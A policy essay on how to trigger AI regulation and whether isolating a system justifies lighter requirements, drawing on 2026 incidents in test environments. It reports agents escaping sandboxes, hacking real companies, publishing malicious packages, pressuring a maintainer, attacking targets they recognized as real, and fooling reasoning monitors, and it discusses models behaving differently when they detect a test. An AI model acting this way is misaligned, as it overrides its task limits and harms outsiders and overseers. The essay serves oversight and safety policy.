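Requirements take money and expertise, so it makes sense to concentrate them where the possible harm is greatest. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have few people who understand advanced AI, and that a rule covering too many systems would draw them away from the most dangerous systems. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) add that deciding in advance how to respond to each level of risk makes companies plan and shows the public how much risk it is accepting.

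Without published tiers, officials may decide case by case, and developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal legislation, says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

A published threshold, however, gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to do this through how they count training compute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's main training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ to generate training data and 10²⁵ to repeat work after crashes. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over California's threshold. Leaving out either the data generation or the repeated work brings the total below the threshold, but the model is just as dangerous.

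A developer that avoids a higher tier by making its model safer, for example by removing the model's knowledge of nerve agents, serves the rule's purpose. Gaming is a problem when a developer can change the measurement without changing the danger, which is easy when the threshold is based on compute and harder when it is based on a good test of the dangerous ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to test for a dangerous ability if finding it brings new duties. A regulator can reverse this incentive by putting a model in the higher tier until its developer shows that it belongs in the lower one. Anthropic took a similar approach voluntarily when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The regulator must still decide which developers have to produce such evidence, but a rough trigger such as compute or spending may be good enough for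 that.

Costly rules may also favor large firms. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that requiring licenses to build or distribute powerful AI would leave fewer companies in the market. Many products would then depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

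Tiers reduce compliance costs for small firms with weak models, which stay in the lower tiers, but not for small firms with highly capable ones. If safety testing costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion on research, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Lowering the standard for the small firm would make little sense when its model is just as dangerous, but a government could do the testing itself or help pay for it.

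The remaining worry about thresholds is that nobody will watch the systems below them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk industries already have rules that apply with or without AI. But Robodebt ran for more than four years even though Australian social security law already required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. A regulator who relies on existing law for the lowest tier should check that somebody is enforcing it.

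### Systems that change after classification

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes why regulators once had reason to think they could foresee new capabilities. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, roughly predicted what a training run would produce. Governments could track those resources, prepare for the next advance and aim their rules at the few companies able to pay for it. But Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

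A customer who pays for more computing at run time can get more ability out of a model that a regulator has already classified. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it reasoned for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini also beat many leading models at mathematics and code. Within months o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-sized o1 in both.

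Users can also raise a system's level by attaching tools, retraining the model on specialist data, or running hundreds of small models in parallel on one job. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own test, and the danger would appear only when someone let them work together.

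Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about testing in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. A program trained to predict loan defaults has one task, so a tester can compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did. A general model can be used for many tasks, and its behavior can change markedly with the prompt or with further training, so testing it in a few setups may reveal little about how it behaves in others.

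Testers can partly address this by testing models at their highest settings, with the best tools attached, and adding a margin for later improvements. But the margin is a guess, and a large margin would put many harmless models in the strictest tier.

Another answer is to make a classification expire when the system changes. Eide and Holt would give a robot permission for one type of task at one site and limit its autonomy according to how it learns. A robot whose software stays fixed could reach the second-highest of six levels. The limit would be one level lower for a robot that learns on site, and normally two levels lower for one that learns from a whole fleet. A serious incident would automatically suspend or revoke the permission.

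To earn conditional autonomy in a care home, for example, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one per 400 hours. Eide and Holt say these numbers are proposals, not tested optima, and the trial looks short. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs help at twice the allowed rate would still pass a 400-hour trial about 41% of the time. Continued monitoring would be more informative than the initial trial.

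Monitoring is possible when a company hosts a model and can see what tools and settings its customers use. Once people can download the weights, nobody can update the classification. The assumption that regulators can learn a system's capability in advance is therefore much safer for hosted models, provided that regulators keep checking.

### Rules for uses

Wang and colleagues would regulate what people do with AI and how it affects others. General models serve so many purposes, from children's stories to legal drafting, that often the only things they share are technical properties such as size and compute. Wang and colleagues think rules based on those properties are broad but shallow, because they leave out what makes a particular use harmful. They would use such measures sparingly and look for safeguards at every step between a system and the people it might hurt.

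The EU AI Act's high-risk list follows this approach. It covers hiring, lending, policing, and decisions by public authorities to grant or reclaim benefits. Robodebt fits the last category, but a scheme based only on capability would put it in the bottom tier.

Even so, the Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and income averaging is such a rule. The Royal Commission avoided this gap by applying its recommendations to automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI.

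Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules about how AI is used can handle the most serious dangers. A tendency to deceive arises while a developer trains a model, and a customer has little chance of detecting or fixing it. Lawmakers would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of systems that may open up new kinds of work.

They also think such rules can cost more than rules for models. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or other important services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. This is a good objection to the bill's wording, but a narrower law could cover only the choice of whom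 to hire.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor regulating use, but they too distrust lists of high-risk fields. An insurer might use AI to read scanned forms or to reject claims, and those two tasks may differ more in risk than insurance does from another industry. The EU Act partly addresses this by exempting systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

### Rules for companies

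Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced systems. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They compare AI developers with banks. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so American law regulates many financial firms as a whole. AI developers resemble banks because they keep changing their models, and a flaw in one model can spread to others that it helps to train or monitor.

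Rules for companies can also cover dangers that are not properties of any model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. The law would also not have to define a "new model", because a company could report any major new abilities it had found at fixed intervals and before risky decisions, however it divided its work into models.

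A company might try to avoid the requirements by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies below the spending threshold. A spending threshold goes out of date just as a compute threshold does, because better methods let a firm build the same dangerous model for less. Even so, they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

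Capability is also part of the trigger in their proposal, because the sample law counts only research aimed at systems with broad abilities comparable to a typical person's or better. A covered company must then decide which of its models need the most care, which it can hardly do without testing their capabilities. Spending may be the better way to choose which companies to supervise, but capability is still the better guide to what those companies should do about each model.

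Lawfare reported in 2026 that the US executive branch was considering supervising companies through a self-regulatory organization. This industry body would set rules that legally bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would stifle development.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the model is the right place to stop harm. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish an advertiser from a criminal trying to steal passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the theft whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on suppliers of dangerous materials and equipment.

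In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools anyone can download have for years been "superhuman" at finding software flaws. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of security work. A test of capability alone would have rated them as dangerous without showing whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

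The essay gives three signs that a government is taking extraordinary measures: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on releasing models above some capability level has at least the first two. A duty to test and report is much milder, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

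Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay general access to a new ability by a few months at most, because rivals and downloadable models catch up. This weakens the case for permanent bans but not for capability tests, since a hospital that learns of a new kind of attack three months early can use the time to repair its systems. They themselves say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

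Derek Thompson, the journalist they were replying to, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities its developers did not expect. If so, defenders may not know what to prepare for until someone tests the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they argue that organizations will not give a system important decisions until it has proved itself on lesser ones. The Australian government launched Robodebt after its own analysis found that income averaging usually gave the wrong figure. Robodebt was not the kind of misbehaving AI Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but it shows that an organization under pressure to save money can ignore a failed test.

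### A common minimum with additions

A regulator can use more than one trigger. Under a combined approach, everyone who uses automation to make important decisions about people would owe them fairness, an explanation and an appeal. Developers of highly capable systems would have further duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the model weights. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* supports the second part, arguing that some foundation models need less oversight than others. The EU AI Act already has rules of both kinds.

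Four cases show what each trigger would catch on its own.

| Case | Capability | Use | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Yes, if the law covers simple automation | No |
| A large developer's model that can help make a biological weapon | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| A small firm's model with the same ability | Yes, if someone tests it | Not reliably | No |
| Theft of a training method from a large developer | No | No | Yes |

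Capability is the only trigger that catches the small firm's model, but it misses Robodebt and the theft. It is therefore a better predictor of harm only when the harm depends on a rare and dangerous ability, regardless of who built the system or what they meant it for.

The main objection to a common minimum is that it could become as burdensome as the Texas bill. That risk is real if lawmakers require long assessments for every minor use. But the duties the Royal Commission recommended would be a small burden for a simple system, since a department could explain income averaging on a web page and publish the formula beside it.

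The requirements would be harder to meet for a more capable system. If a welfare agency replaced its formula for calculating debts with a frontier model, it would still have to tell people how the model had calculated their debts, which it could not do reliably today. The agency could let the model read payslips and draft letters, but it would have to leave the calculation to a published formula that people could check.

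## Does isolation justify lighter requirements?

The operator of an isolated system may ask a regulator for lighter requirements, such as fewer tests or no outside review, because the system can't reach anyone directly. The regulator should agree only if four claims are true:

1. An isolated system can affect the world only through people.
2. The operator can prove that the system is isolated, and the isolation will last.
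3. Tests in isolation show how the system would behave if someone connected it.
4. Isolation doesn't make the system so much less useful that the operator will give it up.

The last two claims matter because few systems stay isolated permanently. A developer who tests a model in isolation usually plans to release it, and an operator who loses too much by keeping a system offline will eventually connect it.

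### People act on what they read

The first claim is true almost by definition for an air-gapped computer that controls no machinery. But a system can do a lot of harm through people.

Suppose a hospital runs a program on an offline computer to look for tumors in chest scans. The hospital needs the same evidence of accuracy as it would if the computer were online. Each year the program reads 20,000 scans, 200 of which show cancer, and it misses 20 of those. If the doctors rely on it, those 20 patients go home without the treatment they need, whether or not the computer is online. Keeping it offline might even make the problem last longer, because the maker can't see the errors or send a correction.

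The diagnostic program harms patients by making mistakes, but a more capable system might also influence the decisions of people who read its output. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't show that an AI could persuade a trained technician to break a security rule, which is a much bigger request than a donation.

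An isolated system may get many chances to persuade someone to connect it. If each conversation had a 1% chance of success, and the conversations were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Rotating the staff would not help much, since the system needs to persuade only one of them. Requiring two people to approve any connection would help more.

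The first claim therefore supports lighter requirements for the offline music generator, because a song gives listeners little reason to do anything dangerous. That reasoning doesn't extend to a system that is unusually persuasive or that people rely on for important decisions.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, models under test reached real outside systems in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The best-documented cases occurred during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work so they could measure everything the models could do.

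| Tester | Date | Intended isolation | Actual connection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 8–13 | No internet, except software packages supplied through an internal server | Agents got past the restrictions | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and copied four private code repositories |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | January onward; found in July and August | No internet | Left open by mistake | Models broke into real organizations' systems and, in one case, deleted records |
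| Meta | Reported in August | No access to real systems | Left open by mistake | A model broke into a real company's systems |
| AISI | July 25–28 | Sealed off from AISI's other systems, but not from the internet | Given on purpose | Agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations; AISI found no resulting harm |

Google's Gemini also broke into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express (September 2026).

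OpenAI's agents gained access despite restrictions. OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated", but the agents could install software through an internal server, so an inspector would classify their access as filtered. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

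Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, left the internet connection open, so Anthropic's models did not have to break out. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the public repository removed it. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that Meta's case was also a mistake in the test environment.

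AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In the worst case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. This is some evidence that people can stop a system that acts through them, although AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm, and by a narrow margin.

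The Anthropic and Meta incidents show that people may believe a system is isolated when it isn't. The OpenAI incident shows that capable agents can get through a real barrier. The AISI incident isn't evidence about whether isolation works, because there was no barrier to the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described their test setups, and none of the three used a physical air gap, so these tests don't show that air gaps fail.

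### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic first blamed the tests, and on July 30 it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself doesn't act as its developers intended. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, also blamed flawed evaluations rather than rogue models.

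In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its mind. It now thought the models had shown two faults: they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

The evidence about Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, is stronger. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behavior when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed each result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real.

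In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test behind their own incident as a simulation and reached a similar conclusion. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models. Wijk and colleagues likewise reported that OpenAI's agents had realized the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway.

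Misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models reached the internet, but not why models in the same test behaved so differently. AISI tested seven models, all with internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs per model. A model that takes unauthorized actions in 10% of runs would have about a 39% chance of taking none in nine. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to attribute to chance.

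The design of the tests still contributed to this behavior. AISI found that some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, and Wijk and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Agents are more likely to look for an illegitimate way to succeed when they have no legitimate one. But in some of AISI's runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond the task.

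Both readings count against lighter requirements for isolated systems. If the tests were at fault, an ordinary mistake can break isolation and go unnoticed for months. If the models were at fault, a system may need close review even while isolated, because it might do harm as soon as someone connects it.

### Checking that a system is isolated

To verify isolation, an inspector has to establish that no connection is open now and that the system can't open one later. The first check can be easy, since a short program inside the test environment can try to reach outside addresses before each run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

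Failures are much harder to find by looking through records afterwards. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Before the incidents, Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples.

Even the full review missed a group of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The affected organizations could not be relied on to report the break-ins either, since neither of the first two that Anthropic reached had noticed one.

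No test can establish that a system will never open a connection. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, so no inspector could have known to check for it. Anthropic asks testers to have each model try to escape, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins. If the model fails, testers learn only that it didn't find a way out with the time and tools it had, and the next model may be better at escaping. This check is therefore least reassuring for the most capable systems, whose operators would gain most from lighter requirements.

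Repairs may not last either. OpenAI's timeline begins well before the attack on Hugging Face:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the internal server that supplied software, and took it offline.
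- On July 7, testing resumed with new restrictions.
- On July 8, agents reached the public internet again.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to the Hugging Face break-in.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Security experts quoted in Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026) want true air gaps for the models with the strongest hacking abilities, which would run on dedicated machines with no physical link to other systems.

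An air gap is easier to inspect than network rules because people can see whether a cable is plugged in. But an air gap is difficult to build around a frontier model. In a typical test, the agent's tools run inside a sealed environment while the model runs on a large cluster elsewhere. Anthropic's recommended setup therefore blocks every outside connection except the one to the model. For a true air gap, the developer would also have to disconnect the cluster or set one aside for testing.

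The second claim is therefore reasonable for a weak system on a separate machine, such as the music generator. For a capable agent behind software restrictions, the operator can show that the connection was closed when last checked, but not that it will stay closed.

### What a sealed test can predict

Passing a test of a dangerous ability shows that a model has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a success a lower bound on what the system can do. Isolation makes a failure even harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked only a tool that it could have quickly downloaded with an internet connection.

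A model's behavior is even harder to predict. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 would act so recklessly. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It later built a simulation of one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

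The newer models may be safer. Anthropic suspects changes in training helped, and has some evidence. But in its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. The test therefore can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested.

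A developer could try to solve this by making simulations more realistic, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that the more often models encounter convincing imitations, the more reason they have to treat real companies as imitations. One of Anthropic's internal models spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was a full replica. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

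Bad behavior in a sealed test should still count against a model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that its surroundings aren't real, because the reasons it gives may be invalid. Good behavior deserves less weight because the model may have recognized the test. Sealed tests can therefore justify stricter requirements more easily than lighter ones, so the third claim is true only for bad results.

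### Realism against safety

The incidents started a debate in August 2026 about whether cybersecurity tests should take place online. In a report carried by Claims Journal, Bloomberg explained that connecting the tests to the internet would be a major change, because technology companies have long isolated the environments where they run dangerous software so that it can't do damage elsewhere.

A tester may want to connect a model to the internet to learn what a criminal could do with it, since a criminal would be connected too. Without a connection, the model can't look up a recently published flaw or download a program it needs. The tester might then underestimate the model, and its developer might release it with weak safeguards. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, said testers need to get as close as possible to the threat they are trying to measure. His company's misconfigurations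 had accidentally let models reach the internet, but he and others argued that some models may need controlled access.

The argument against testing on the real internet is that the people the agent contacts never agreed to take part. A software maintainer faces the same danger whether a message comes from a test agent or a criminal. Since the test is meant to prevent harm to outsiders, it needs a very good reason to use the real internet if it harms them.

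AISI explains that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The same connection became more dangerous because a more capable model was using it.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre:

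- It put tighter controls on internet access. Staff must now justify each decision to allow it, whereas in these tests it had been the default.
- It began monitoring tests as they run, so that staff or software can stop an agent before it acts outside its task. In July, AISI had noticed the problem only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.
- It reviewed how it designs tests. They should now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and staff check that each task has a permitted solution.

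AISI thus chose a middle course between open access and complete isolation. Testers can often keep much of the realism by, for example, letting an agent download approved tools while blocking it from sending messages or creating accounts. Such a test will miss anything a criminal could do only by contacting people. To measure that, testers could hire volunteers to play the targets inside the sealed environment.

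Anthropic chose a stricter default, under which its cybersecurity tests should have no internet access. When an outside tester needs an exception for an unreleased model, the company first considers whether monitoring can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits. It has also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

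The Australian government's cybersecurity advice, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 12, 2026), covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with weakened safeguards. It advises organizations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, give it few permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, and practice emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

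That warning fits what happened at Anthropic, where the prompt stated that there was no internet access but nothing blocked it. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

None of this advice treats isolation as a reason to do less. An organization that follows it has to isolate the agent, check the isolation, watch the test and prepare for failure. But the Australian guidance covers only test environments, and most systems used for ordinary work can't be confined to them.

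### The cost of staying offline

How much usefulness a system loses in isolation depends on what it is for. The music generator loses almost none, because its owner can still play the songs. The hospital's program loses updates and some convenience. An agent that answers email or manages a company's cloud servers cannot do its job at all.

Isolation also slows the work of developers and testers. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter network controls. Anthropic stopped some of its higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks, and part of it was still on hold at the end of August. AISI's most dangerous tests were suspended for about two months. That pause also had a safety drawback, because AISI could learn less about what new models could do while it lasted.

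The costs of isolation affect how long it lasts. Stix and colleagues argued that the more useful a system becomes, the more its owner gains by lifting restrictions on it. An operator who promises to keep a valuable agent offline for years is promising to turn down more money each year. A regulator who grants lighter requirements in return would need to check regularly that the operator is keeping the promise.

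The fourth claim is therefore most plausible for systems that barely need a connection. Lighter requirements are safest for these systems, but such systems are often narrow and would face few requirements anyway, so the reduction would make little difference.

### What isolation does well

Isolation can be worth requiring even when it is a poor reason to remove other requirements. Its greatest benefit is limiting damage from failures that nobody predicted. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because the harm in every case depended on a connection that should not have existed. In AISI's test, too, no agent tried to break through the barrier around the institute's own systems.

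Isolation also gives defenders time, though probably only the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan expected from restrictions in general. AISI found that recent open-weight models had about the same hacking ability as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use the delay only if the developer tells them what the model can do, so lighter requirements that excused the developer from testing or reporting would waste much of it.

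A third benefit is protection against theft. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic can help even without a full block. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. At a megabyte a second, copying would take about eleven and a half days. That is barely longer than the eleven days OpenAI took to detect suspicious activity after its agents got out in July, so someone also needs to watch the traffic.

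Isolation is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the other safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail for the same reasons. No technique is guaranteed to work, so developers combine several in the hope that they won't all fail together. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same problem defeats both.

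Anthropic found an example of such a shared failure when it tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The same error would have defeated both the model's training and the monitor. A disconnected cable would still have stopped the package from reaching anyone, even if both of those safeguards had failed.

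This is a good argument for requiring isolation alongside alignment training, monitoring and testing, but not for dropping any of them. An operator who isolates a system and then stops monitoring it again relies on a single layer of defense.

### Which duties isolation should change

Isolation should remove only the duties that exist because of a connection. EU product law already treats a dishwasher that can't go online this way. The owner of the offline music generator doesn't need limits on posting or a way to take songs down, but must add both before connecting it.

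Other duties should stay in place. The hospital still has to show that its diagnostic program is accurate, and a developer with an isolated frontier model still has to test it for dangerous abilities and protect its weights from employees with access.

Isolating a highly capable system also creates work. Somebody has to check the barrier before each use, monitor the system, limit who can talk to it and approve any change to its connections. These duties would be pointless for a connected shopping assistant. An isolated frontier model may therefore face more requirements than a weaker, connected system.

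Isolation can justify lighter requirements for moderately capable models. Suppose a law firm runs such a model on an air-gapped computer to summarize old contracts. Tests show no dangerous abilities, and a lawyer checks each summary. A regulator could reasonably excuse the firm from continuous monitoring for attempted break-ins, because there is little the model could break into and no sign that it has the ability. The exemption should end if the firm connects the computer to a network or installs a stronger model.

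Isolation should not reduce the duty to report incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They would also have to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require these reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

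The exemption makes sense for most tests, because red teams would otherwise have to report the bad behavior they deliberately provoke. But it would also cover a test in which an AI system escaped and hurt somebody. The bill cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, although its text is dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's agents were in structured testing throughout the incident.

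The companies disclosed their incidents, but no general rule required them to, and whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests is still in dispute. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, but it proposes shared good practice rather than requirements. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for tests but end it as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.
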